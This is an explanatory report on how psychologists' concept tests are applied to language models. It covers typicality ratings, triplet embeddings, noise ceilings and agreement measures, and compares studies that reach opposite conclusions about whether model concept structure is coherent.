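# Why studies of concepts in language models disagree, and what evidence a claim needs

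## How concepts are tested in people and in language models

Researchers now give large language models the tests that psychologists use to study human concepts, but they have drawn opposite conclusions from similar tests. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* that people's concepts keep their structure from one test to the next and that a model's do not. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* that models develop object concepts with fundamental similarities to people's.

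### Concepts and graded membership

Psychologists use "category" for a set of things in the world, such as all trucks, and "concept" for a person's mental representation of that set, which can be mistaken. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter in an online psychology textbook, gives the example of a student who has never seen a particular classroom projector but still knows what it is for. On learning that it has a halogen bulb, the student will expect other projectors to have one too. We can't assume that a language model has a mind, so this report uses the more neutral term *concept representation* for whatever in a person or a model stores what a kind of thing is and guides answers about it.

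Nobody has found a definition without counterexamples for most everyday categories, though many scholars long assumed that concepts work like definitions. If a dog is defined as a four-legged animal that barks, then everything with those properties is a dog, and every dog is a dog to the same degree. But some dogs lose a leg and some never bark, so this definition wrongly excludes them.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat category membership as a matter of degree. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975) she asked 209 students to rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, birds and furniture, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Her instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, even to someone who would rather own the Pekinese. The students agreed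 closely. When Rosch split them at random into halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. What she measured is called *typicality*, and it also predicts much other behaviour. For example, people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, and they learn typical members of a category earlier.

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked what makes some members of a category more typical than others. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories. Hardly any attribute applied to all 20 members of a category, but typical members shared many attributes with one another. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis gave each item a score that rose with the number of other members sharing its attributes,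 and in every category this score correlated with typicality at 0.84 or more. Other participants rated how similar pairs of members were. When the researchers mapped these ratings for each of five categories, the items with the most shared attributes lay near the centre. Rating typicality, listing attributes and comparing pairs thus produced much the same ordering, though different people did each task. Suresh and colleagues later used this agreement as the human standard for judging language models.

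People's answers are not always stable, however. Noba's chapter describes an experiment in which people judged category membership twice, two weeks apart, and changed their answers on up to 22 percent of borderline questions, such as whether an olive is a fruit. Typicality ratings also don't settle what a person stores. It could be a summary of the category that weights common features heavily (prototype theory) or a collection of remembered examples (exemplar theory). Both theories can explain why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does.

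### From text to answer in a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's list with a weighted mix of the lists for the tokens around it, so "bat" has different numbers in a passage about caves than in one about baseball. These changing lists are the model's *internal activity*.

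The model uses its internal activity to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "A robin is a kind of", "bird" might get 0.9 and "thrush" 0.04. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, it always picks the most likely token.

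A researcher can therefore look for a concept in a language model's internal activity, its word probabilities or its finished answer. Psychologists who test people usually have only the answer and the time it took, unless they also record brain activity. The way a study obtains a response is called *elicitation*.

### Five tests, with a sample item for each

**Typicality rating.** The rater sees the word "fruit" with "apple" below it and writes a number for how typical a fruit the apple is. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same question, on a scale where 10 was the most typical, and averaged ten answers for each item. Their human data came instead from a production task, in which people name as many fruits as they can, usually in a limited time, and an item counts as typical if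 many people name it. A model's rating and the speed with which a word comes to a person's mind may not reflect the same thing, although both are called typicality.

In a **feature listing** test, participants see a word and write down properties of what it names. Rosch and Mervis's instructions gave two wheels, pedals and handlebars as examples for "bicycle". They also warned against free association, since a bicycle may remind someone of their father, but "father" is not an attribute of bicycles. Many studies add a second stage of yes/no checks, because people leave out properties they know, such as that dogs breathe. When Suresh and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, they first collected 580 features for 30 tools and reptiles. They then asked about every combination of thing and feature, such as whether alligators are ectothermic. The lists had filled 786 of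 the 17,400 cells in the resulting table. After the checks, 7,845 cells held a yes, so analyses of the raw lists and of the checked table use largely different data.

In **pairwise similarity rating**, a participant rates how similar two things are, such as a hammer and a saw, from 1 (extremely dissimilar) to 7 (extremely similar). This is the most direct way to ask about similarity, but the participant must use the scale the same way from the first pair to the last, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items. Thirty items make 435 pairs, and 1,854 items make about 1.7 million.

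In the **triplet task**, a participant sees three items and picks the odd one out. For example, in *VICE* (2022), a paper on analysing such answers, the items are suit, flamingo and car, and picking the flamingo means judging suit and car to be the most similar pair. Another version fixes one item as a reference: "Which item is most similar to penguin: robin or salmon?" *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gave this version to 77 models. Guessing is right a third of the time with the odd one out and half the time with a fixed reference, so raw accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

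A triplet task doesn't require anyone to use a rating scale consistently, and the third item supplies a context for comparing the other two. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) give the example of a tomato, milk and a table. The tomato goes with the milk, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may well go with the wine, since both are drinks.

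**Naming a thing from its description.** The participant reads "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and should answer "moon". Unlike the other four tests, this reverse-dictionary test has a correct answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave it to LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta. The model produced the expected word 80 percent of the time after seeing one solved example and 89 percent of the time after seeing 24. The researchers were at least as interested in the model's internal activity just before it answered. "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to activity similar to that for the first description, even though the two share almost no words. Descriptions also avoid the ambiguity of a bare word like "bat".

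### How triplet answers become an embedding

A single triplet answer provides very little information, but a large number of them can yield an *embedding*, a list of numbers for each item that places it in a space where similar items lie close together. The pattern of distances among all the items is their *similarity structure*.

Suppose 100 people pick the odd one out in each of the four triplets that can be made from robin, penguin, salmon and hammer. Nearly everyone picks the hammer whenever it appears. In the triplet without it, 67 people pick the salmon, 24 the robin and 9 the penguin. The following embedding reproduces these answers.

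| Item | Animal | Bird | Water | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Penguin | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salmon | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the method of Zheng and colleagues, the similarity of two items is their dot product: multiply the two numbers in each column and add up the results. Robin and penguin get 2×2 + 2×1 = 6, penguin and salmon get 5, robin and salmon get 4. The probability that people choose a pair as the most similar is *e* raised to that pair's similarity, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all three pairs. For robin and penguin, with salmon as the odd one out:

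e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵ + e⁴) = 403 / (403 + 148 + 55) ≈ 0.67

With the hammer in place of the salmon, the sum becomes 403 / (403 + 1 + 1), which is above 0.99.

A real analysis works from the answers to the numbers. The algorithm starts with random values, computes how probable they make the observed answers, and adjusts them step by step to make those answers more probable. A penalty on large values pushes numbers that do little to explain the data towards zero, which can eliminate whole columns. Zheng and colleagues began with 90 columns and kept 49. Finally, a person looks at the items with high values in each column and gives it a heading, such as "animal", based on what it probably means.

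Four triplets cannot determine sixteen numbers, and many other tables would fit the toy answers equally well. Larger data sets reduce the number of tables that fit, but still leave more than one. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their analysis from 11 further random starts, they got between 47 and 50 columns, and could closely match about 39 of them between any two runs. The overall similarity structure is therefore a safer basis for an argument than the meaning of one column. Studdiford and colleagues estimated that 128 items in 30 dimensions need about 26,900 randomly chosen triplets (128 × 30 × log₂ 128), and collected 35,000 from each model.

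### The THINGS data and the noise ceiling

Much of the recent work draws its human answers from THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects with 26,107 photographs. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) published 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on these objects, from 12,340 people recruited online, in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. These judgements cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, and an embedding fitted to them predicts the rest. The embedding's 66 dimensions have meanings such as "animal-related" and "colourful". An extension of the database, *THINGSplus*, adds human typicality ratings for the members of 53 categories.

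Du and colleagues copied this design. They collected 4.7 million triplet judgements from models on the same 1,854 objects and also arrived at 66 dimensions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The people in the THINGS studies could see each object's colour and shape in photographs without captions, whereas a text-only model must work from a word or a description.

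Even a perfect model of human judgement could not predict every answer in such data, because people disagree. In the toy example, always guessing "salmon" for robin, penguin and salmon is the best strategy, and it is right 67 times in 100. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach. Zheng and colleagues estimated it by showing each triplet to at least 20 people and averaging the share who gave the majority answer, which came to 67 percent. Hebart and colleagues found a ceiling of about 68 percent in the larger data set, and their embedding, fitted to human answers, reached 64 percent.

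How good a raw score is depends on the ceiling. Xu and colleagues used LLaMA3-70B's internal activity to predict human triplet choices and were right 52 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time and the ceiling is near 68 percent, so their accuracy was a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling.

Hebart and colleagues also gave the same person some triplets more than once, and estimated the ceiling within a person at about 86 percent. This is probably a little high, since the repeats came only 16 to 20 trials later and some people may have remembered their answer. Even so, the gap between 68 and 86 percent suggests that much of the "noise" in the pooled data is disagreement among people who are each fairly consistent. A model that matches the pooled data may therefore not match exactly how any one person thinks.

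### Three measures of agreement

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For lists without negative numbers, it ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same direction). In the table above, robin and penguin have a dot product of 6 and lengths of 2.83 and 2.45, so their cosine is 6 / (2.83 × 2.45) = 0.87. For penguin and salmon, it is 5 / (2.45 × 2.24) = 0.91. The penguin is therefore closer to the salmon by cosine, although it is closer to the robin by dot product. A study has to state which measure it used, and ideally whether the other gives the same result.

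Both measures also treat similarity as symmetrical, so a penguin is as similar to a robin as a robin is to a penguin. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements break the rules that distances obey, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same objection to tests of this kind on models.

*Spearman correlation* measures whether two sets of scores put items in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact reversal. *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (Uyeda and Mandler, 1980) gives average ratings for 840 words. On its scale, where 1 is the most typical, the ratings for fruit include orange at 1.14, banana at 1.70, strawberry at 2.02, fig at 4.32 and tomato at 5.28. A hypothetical model might rate banana 1.0, orange 1.1, strawberry 1.2, tomato 1.3 and fig 1.4. Two neighbouring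 pairs have swapped places, so four items are each one rank off. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference in rank and *n* is the number of items, and it gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That would usually be called strong agreement, even though the model rates banana and tomato as almost equally typical fruits, because Spearman correlation ignores the size of the gaps between ratings.

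Whether a correlation is high also depends on how closely groups of people agree with each other. Uyeda and Mandler compared their ratings with Rosch's and found a Spearman correlation of 0.92 for fruit and 0.66 for birds. A model that correlates at 0.66 with Rosch's bird ratings therefore matches them as well as a second group of American students did.

*Procrustes fitting* compares two whole embeddings. The numbers in an embedding have no natural origin, orientation or unit, much as two maps of one town may differ in scale and in which way is up. The procedure therefore shifts, rotates, flips and rescales one embedding to bring its points as close as possible to the matching points of the other, then measures the remaining mismatch. Suppose human answers place robin, penguin, salmon and hammer along a line at 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a model's answers place them at 60, 20, 40 and 0. Flipping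 and shrinking the model's line brings robin and hammer close to their human positions, but penguin and salmon remain in the wrong order. After the best fit, the squared distances between matching points add up to 7.2, while the squared distances of the human points from their own average add up to 20. The *share of variance explained* is 1 − 7.2/20 = 0.64, or 64 percent. If the model had placed the items at 60, 40, 20 and 0, the share would be 100 percent. With few items and many dimensions, rotation can produce a decent fit by chance, so researchers need to compare a score with what chance would give.

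Studdiford and colleagues used this share to compare each model's embedding with the human one from THINGS. Used this way, it measures *alignment with humans*, which is how closely a model's similarity structure matches people's. Suresh and colleagues also applied Procrustes fitting to pairs of embeddings from the same model, such as one from its feature lists and one from its triplet answers. That comparison measures *coherence*, which is how closely the similarity structures that different tasks draw from one source agree. A model can score well on alignment in one task and still have low coherence across tasks.

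## Stating the claim: stable concepts or answers that change with the task

Suppose a researcher announces that a language model has a human-like concept of crocodiles. The announcement could rest on any of four findings:

1. The model answers correctly. It says yes when someone asks whether crocodiles lay eggs.
2. Its answers match people's. It picks the same odd one out as most people do, or rates crocodiles as equally typical reptiles.
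3. Its internal structure matches people's. In its internal activity, crocodiles lie close to alligators and far from hammers, in roughly the proportions that human judgements suggest.
4. One structure underlies its answers across tasks. The arrangement of reptiles behind its feature lists is also the one behind its similarity ratings and triplet choices.

Papers often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, but one can be true without the other. An olive is botanically a fruit, so a model that always calls it one is correct but doesn't match people, who hesitate. A triplet such as robin, penguin and salmon has a popular answer but no correct one. A model that had memorised published ratings would match people without arranging anything internally as they do. A model that judged similarity by alphabetical order in every task would be coherent, but it would not judge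 similarity as people do.

Suresh and colleagues tested whether a model's answers match people's and whether one structure underlies them. Xu and colleagues tested whether a model names things correctly, whether its internal structure resembles people's, and whether that structure holds when the context changes. Their conclusions are mostly about different claims, even though they sound like opposites.

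### Three tasks on thirty items

The earlier of the two projects began with *Behavioral estimates of conceptual structure are robust across tasks in humans* (Suresh, Padua and colleagues, 2023), which compared feature lists and triplets in people and GPT-3. The published paper added pairwise similarity ratings and two open models from Google, FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2. All three tasks covered the same 15 tools and 15 reptiles, a narrow set that almost anyone would divide into those two groups.

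The human feature lists came from existing Belgian data, in which 1,003 participants listed features in Dutch and four raters then judged which features applied to which things. The human triplet answers came from 18 American online workers, who each answered 200 triplets in English. Despite the differences in language, country and task, the three-dimensional embeddings from these two sources shared 96 percent of their variance. The two comparisons that involved pairwise ratings gave 84 and 72 percent.

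GPT-3 answered the same triplets as the workers. Its triplet embedding predicted 78 percent of its held-out answers, and the human embedding predicted 75 percent of the held-out human answers. Within this one task, then, GPT-3's choices were about as predictable as people's. The next table gives the percentage of variance that each of GPT-3's structures shared with each human structure.

| GPT-3's structure | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human pairwise ratings |
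|---|---|---|---|
| Checked feature lists | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| Triplets | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| Pairwise ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

GPT-3's checked feature lists matched people's pairwise ratings more closely than either of the other human structures did. GPT-3's own pairwise ratings did badly by comparison, and they explained less than half the variance in its feature and triplet structures.

The FLAN models had more basic trouble. FLAN-T5-XXL's pairwise ratings did not separate the reptiles from the tools. Both FLAN models judged a shovel to be more similar to an alligator than to a spanner, whereas two versions of GPT-3 chose the spanner. When the options were a caiman and a crocodile, FLAN-UL2 once answered "Dangerous". Such an answer shows that the model failed to do the task, but it is little evidence of how the model relates reptiles to one another.

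Suresh and colleagues concluded that the models' structures do not cohere, and suggested why. According to one account of human memory, a common conceptual "core" guides behaviour in many tasks and changes little between them. In a language model, however, the numbers that represent each word depend on the surrounding text, so it is unclear whether a word means anything apart from its context. A model may therefore have no such core, and may organise its knowledge differently whenever the instructions change.

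### Whether GPT-3 lacks a conceptual core

The numbers support this inference less well than the paper's title suggests. GPT-3's feature and triplet structures shared 72 percent of their variance, which equals the lowest figure for any pair of human structures. The paper's statement that no pair of model structures was as coherent as the human ones is therefore true only if the weakest human pair is excluded. Comparing the same two tasks is fairer, and it shows a real difference in coherence, since people's structures shared 96 percent of their variance. But GPT-3's feature lists still account for nearly three quarters of the variance in its triplet structure, so its answers on the two tasks plainly draw on something in common.

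The paper's conclusion also conflicts with its results. It lists triplet judgements among the tasks whose structures did not align with people's, though the results show alignment of 82, 80 and 69 percent. The sentence probably survives from the earlier version, in which GPT-3's triplets explained less than half the variance in both the human structures and GPT-3's own feature structure. The published paper gives 72 percent for GPT-3's own feature structure. Whatever the cause, GPT-3's coherence on this pair of tasks rose by more than 20 points between versions, while the human figure rose from 90 to 96 percent.

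The case for a missing core rests largely on pairwise ratings, and that test may be faulty. People simply rated how similar two things were from 1 to 7, while GPT-3's prompt gave every number a label, including "likely dissimilar" for 3 and "likely similar" for 5. These labels confuse how similar two things are with how sure the rater is. GPT-3's ratings also agreed poorly with every human structure, as we would expect if the test were faulty.

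Unreliable measurement lowers coherence even if the model has a single structure. The *reliability* of a task is the correlation between its results and those of a repeat. If two tasks measure the same thing with independent errors, the expected correlation between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, that is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so the tasks would share only 36 percent of their variance. The formula is for ordinary correlations and is only a rough guide to Procrustes scores, but noise lowers both. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to run each task at least twice. They also need to change the wording or order for the second run, because an exact repeat at temperature zero should return the same answers.

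As a check, Suresh and colleagues also had some models reason step by step before answering. This brought the models' structures closer to people's, but it raised coherence in only some of them, and never to the human level. The result supports the paper's conclusion, because step-by-step reasoning should probably have helped more if careless answers were the only problem.

The argument from architecture is weaker, because the relations among concepts could stay the same while the numbers for each word change. If the numbers for "crocodile", "alligator" and "hammer" all shift by the same amount, the distances between the words don't change. Whether this happens has to be tested, and Xu and colleagues studied a similar question.

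Papers still cite the result as a finding about language models in general. For example, *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites it as showing a fundamental difference between people, whose structures stay consistent, and models, whose structures vary with the task.

### One task with many sets of examples

Xu and colleagues used only one task, naming a thing from its description. They drew the solved examples from a random fifth of the THINGS objects and tested LLaMA3-70B on the rest, recording its activity in the second-to-last layer. They also ran the naming task on 66 other open models.

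To compare two sets of examples, they computed how similar the model's activity was for every pair of concepts under each set, then correlated the two lists of similarities. A high correlation means that the same concepts lie close together whichever examples came first. Their reference was the structure that LLaMA3-70B formed after 120 examples. With one example, the correlation with this reference was 0.80. It rose to 0.97 with 24 examples and changed little after that. The result did not depend on the similarity measure. With cosine similarity, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.96.

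The researchers also tried to mislead the model. In the prompt, they paired the description it would have to name with an arbitrary label instead of the right word, such as the description of the moon with the letter K. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it moved towards the right word. Its answer thus depended heavily on the context. The smaller LLaMA3-8B never fully recovered from the misleading example.

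Models that named more than 70 percent of the objects correctly had very similar structures, while the structures of models below 50 percent differed in many ways. Models whose structures were closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on standard tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83.

The 0.97 measures LLaMA3-70B's agreement with itself, and the comparisons between models involve no people, so none of these figures measures alignment with humans. Separate analyses tested that. Similarities from the model's activity correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of 999 word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older set of word embeddings. When Xu and colleagues assigned each of 962 objects to the category with the nearest average, the result matched the human label 91 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for FastText. The structure also predicted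 some of the brain activity of three people looking at pictures of the objects. It was worst at predicting human choices that depended on colour, and also did poorly with texture and shape, which may be hard to learn from text alone.

Correct naming is weaker evidence than it looks. LLaMA3-70B's accuracy fell only from 89 to 83 percent with rewritten descriptions, and the model still named 78 percent of the objects after the researchers shuffled all the words in each description. So the model can name most objects from the words alone, without working out how they fit together.

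The stability result also has limits. Each object's description stayed the same across sets of examples, so some of the agreement may come from identical text. The structure settled only after about two dozen examples. The evidence shows that the choice of examples hardly matters once there are enough of them, which is a narrower finding than the context-independence Xu and colleagues claim. They also note that models do not necessarily use these representations in ordinary text generation.

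### How both results can hold

Suresh and colleagues compared answers across different tasks, while Xu and colleagues compared internal activity across different examples in the same task. One model could easily produce both results. For example, a model might place alligators next to crocodiles whenever it names things from descriptions, whichever examples it is given, but rate nearly every pair a 5 when asked about similarity. It would score very high on stability across examples and very low on coherence across tasks.

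The figures are not comparable either. Suresh and colleagues reported shared variance, which behaves like a squared correlation, while Xu and colleagues reported plain correlations. Squaring 0.80 gives 0.64, so the structure that LLaMA3-70B formed from a single example would look less stable as shared variance. Even after squaring, the two measures treat distances differently, so GPT-3's 72 percent and LLaMA3-70B's 0.97 cannot be meaningfully ranked.

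To separate the two kinds of stability, a study has to test one model on the same items in several tasks, with several wordings or sets of examples for each task. It then has to compare the agreement within tasks with the agreement between them.

| Agreement within a task | Agreement between tasks | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The tasks may draw on one structure |
| High | Low | The structure behind the answers changes with the task |
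| Low | Low | The tests are too noisy to tell |

The three-task study measured mainly the middle column, and the naming study measured only the left one. Even high agreement in both columns would not prove that the model uses a single structure, because it could have learned a separate method for each task, and those methods could happen to agree. To test whether it uses a single structure, researchers have to interfere with that structure and see how the answers change.

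### Evidence from newer models

Studdiford and colleagues report that, in newer models, the two versions of the triplet task (odd one out and fixed reference) yield comparable structures. But in both versions the model judges which of three things are most alike, so comparing them is a weak test of coherence.

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used tasks that differ more from each other. They tested eight open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 common nouns. In a forced-choice task, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it, repeating this until every other noun in the set had appeared once as an option. In a free-association task, it gave five associated words for each noun, 126 times. They used the answers from each task to measure how similar the nouns were to one another, then correlated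 these similarities with those in the same model's internal activity.

The average correlation with the models' internal structure was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. FastText, which uses no data from these models, reached 0.20, slightly higher than the models' own free associations. A researcher who had only the free associations might conclude that the models' knowledge was poorly organised, even though the same models' forced choices show considerably more order.

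Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to how the answers were distributed. Both tasks produced about 630 answers per noun. In forced choice, each candidate came up only once, so the answers were all different words. In free association, any word was allowed, but the answers included only about 22 different words per noun on average, so two related nouns could easily share few answers. The gap was widest for abstract words, such as those for feelings, and smaller for animals, plants and food.

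This explanation fits some of GPT-3's results. Its raw feature lists left most of the table of things and features empty, and they matched the human structures less well than the checked lists did. But the explanation can't account for GPT-3's pairwise ratings, which covered all 435 pairs. Those must have failed for another reason, which could be the wording, the use of the scale or a real lack of coherence.

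For at least one kind of task, it is clearer whether a model uses the structure that researchers find in it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, returned to naming things from descriptions, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. They looked for the part of the model's internal activity whose structure persists from the middle layers to the late ones. Then they corrupted the prompt, for instance by changing the descriptions in the examples, and copied over only this part of the activity from a run with the intact prompt. Doing this at about the 40th of the model's 80 layers reversed 91 percent of the drop in the log-probability of the right word. When they corrupted the final description instead, it reversed up to 98 percent. Copying a random part of the same size had much less effect.

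They also deleted the shared part. At the layers where this had the most effect, the probability of the right word fell to less than 40 percent of its former value, but the model did not fail completely, so it must have other ways to reach the answer. In a further test, they measured the difference in activity between one concept and another under one set of examples, and added it to the activity under a second set. The model's prediction shifted towards the other concept, almost as strongly as when they measured the difference under the second set itself. The relations among concepts therefore carry over from one context to the next, and the model uses them to answer.

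Similar interventions worked on four simpler tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's antonym. But all four tasks use solved examples followed by a question, and each transfer was between sets of examples for the same task. Transfer from naming to similarity rating would test for a conceptual core much more directly.

### When overlap between tasks is a fault

In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) treat agreement between tasks as a possible sign that knowledge is missing, whereas so far it has counted in a model's favour. They built three word networks each for people, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from the same list of about 12,000 words. In each set, one network linked each word to its free associations, such as "doctor" to "hospital", another to the words in its definition, and the third to its synonyms, antonyms,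 broader terms and narrower terms.

The researchers then merged the networks step by step and calculated how much structural information each merger lost. For people, the best result kept all three networks separate. For both models, it merged the associations with the category relations and kept only the definitions separate. Abramski and colleagues conclude that the models lack some of the category knowledge that people have. They found that the models often gave associations when the prompt asked for a stricter relation. For example, the word "chair" has no antonym, but the models were likely to answer "table" when asked for one.

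In the human data, gender-stereotyped links, such as the one between "man" and "doctor", were stronger in the associations than in the definitions and categories across four topics. The models showed no consistent pattern.

In the human data, the associations came from thousands of participants, but the definitions and category relations came from WordNet, a reference database that specialists compiled. Part of the separation could therefore reflect the difference between ordinary people answering quickly and experts compiling a reference work. Participants asked for the opposite of "chair" might well say "table" too. Abramski and colleagues warn that different prompts could have changed the models' networks.

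Their reasoning nonetheless exposes a gap in the usual argument about coherence. Suresh and colleagues treated disagreement between tasks as a fault in GPT-3, while Abramski and colleagues treated overlap between tasks as a fault in Mistral and Llama 3. Both can be right, because the tasks measure different relations. Triplets and pairwise ratings both measure how alike two things are, so their structures ought to agree. Associations and categories ought to differ, because doctors and hospitals are closely associated but a doctor is not a kind of hospital. A researcher therefore has to state before the test which tasks should agree and how closely. The best standard is how closely people's answers agree across the same two tasks, which for feature lists and triplets was 96 percent.

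## Choosing what to measure: answers, word probabilities or internal activity

A researcher can test whether a model treats robins as more typical birds than penguins in three ways: by asking the model for a rating, by comparing the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" with its probability after "A penguin is a", or by measuring how close "robin" and "penguin" each are to "bird" in the model's internal activity. Typicality is a good case for comparing these methods because researchers have used all three to study it, partly with the same human ratings.

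*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) used word probabilities. *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection* (Heyman and Heyman, 2023) used ratings given by the model. *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4* (Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) used such ratings too, and also tried embeddings. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) measured internal activity in more than 40 models and concluded that models capture the boundaries between categories but not most of the structure within them.

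| Study | Model | Route | Human norms | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | BERT, GPT-2 and others from 2018 to 2020 | Word probability | Rosch (1975), 10 categories | 0.24 to 0.41 |
| Heyman and Heyman | GPT-3.5 | Prompted rating | English-language norms, 11 categories | 0.63 |
| Heyman and Heyman | GPT-3.5 | Prompted rating | Dutch-language norms, 15 categories | 0.56 |
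| Le Mens and colleagues | GPT-4 | Prompted rating | 1,000 books, rated as mysteries | 0.90 |
| Le Mens and colleagues | GPT-3 | Prompted rating | The same books | −0.06 |
| Le Mens and colleagues | OpenAI's ada-002 | Similarity of embeddings | The same books | 0.76 |
| Shani and colleagues | BERT-large | Internal activity, input layer | Rosch (1975) | 0.28 |
| Shani and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Internal activity, input layer | Rosch (1975) | 0.16 |
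| Shani and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Internal activity, a later layer | Rosch (1975) | 0.02 |

GPT-4's 0.90 and Llama 3's 0.02 come from different models, routes, items and raters, so the table can't show which route is best. The newest model in the table dates from 2024, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for describing current systems.

### The probability of a category word

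For each of the 565 items in Rosch's data, Misra and colleagues computed the log-probability of the category word after a phrase such as "A robin is a". Within each category, only the item changes and the measured word stays the same. If they had measured the probability of the item instead, rare words would have looked atypical. The way a model splits words would also have distorted the result. For example, RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and "ich" is almost certain to follow "ostr".

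Every model's probabilities correlated positively with the human ratings. As a baseline, Misra and colleagues used a model that only counts sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. It had the lowest correlation, but several of the smaller neural models did only slightly better. Stock phrases may therefore explain a good part of what looks like knowledge of typicality.

A second experiment used the fact that people generalise more readily from typical examples. Someone who learns that robins have an unfamiliar property is more likely to conclude that all birds have it than someone who learns the same about penguins. Misra and colleagues gave the models sentences with invented words, such as "Robins can dax", and measured the probability of "All birds can dax" as the next sentence. They also ran two controls, one with the words of the first sentence shuffled and one with the category in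 the second sentence changed to a wrong one, such as fruit. The two controls accounted for 43 percent of the variance in the original scores. Most of this came from the wrong-category control, so the models tended to repeat the invented property whatever the sentence was about. After the researchers removed these effects, the models' sensitivity to typicality was still positive but modest.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the first experiment and objected to how the original had combined the categories. Some category words are more probable than others whichever item comes before them. Suppose people rank six things by typicality in the order robin, hammer, eagle, saw, penguin, anvil. Within each category, a model ranks the items as people do, but it gives "bird" a higher probability than "tool"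 throughout, so its order is robin, eagle, penguin, hammer, saw, anvil. The Spearman correlation is 1 within each category but only 0.71 across all six items. The pooled correlation can therefore be low even when agreement within categories is good.

When Roberts and colleagues analysed each category separately, they found significant correlations between typicality and word probability in nearly all of them, but the size of the correlation varied widely. They also created 50 variants of each model by switching off a random tenth of its units. The pooled correlation across these variants was lower than for the original models, which suggests that a single model can overstate the effect. In categories whose members are common in BERT's training text, typicality explained up to about 20 percent of the variance in the probabilities. An item's frequency in that text did not correlate with its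 typicality, which counts against word frequency as a rival explanation.

The weakness of using word probabilities is that a model learns how likely a sentence is to appear in text. As Roberts and colleagues point out, people seldom say anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird". A model that has learned this may give the sentence a low probability even if it has stored the fact.

### Ratings on request

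Heyman and Heyman asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to rate lists of items on the scales that the human participants had used. With the Dutch-language norms, they could also compare ChatGPT with individual people. They added its ratings to those of the 28 participants who had rated each category and calculated how closely each rater agreed with the average. ChatGPT agreed with the average more closely than any participant for musical instruments, but less closely than any participant for birds. Across all 15 categories, its agreement was slightly below the typical participant's.

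They asked ChatGPT for all the ratings again a few days later. The two sets correlated at 0.86 on average for the Dutch-language items and 0.84 for the English ones, close to the 0.87 that an earlier study found for people retested after a day. Random variation in ChatGPT's answers therefore explains little of its disagreement with people. By the formula for unreliable measurements in the previous section, a reliability of 0.84 would allow a correlation of about 0.92 with perfectly reliable human norms, but the actual correlation was about 0.6.

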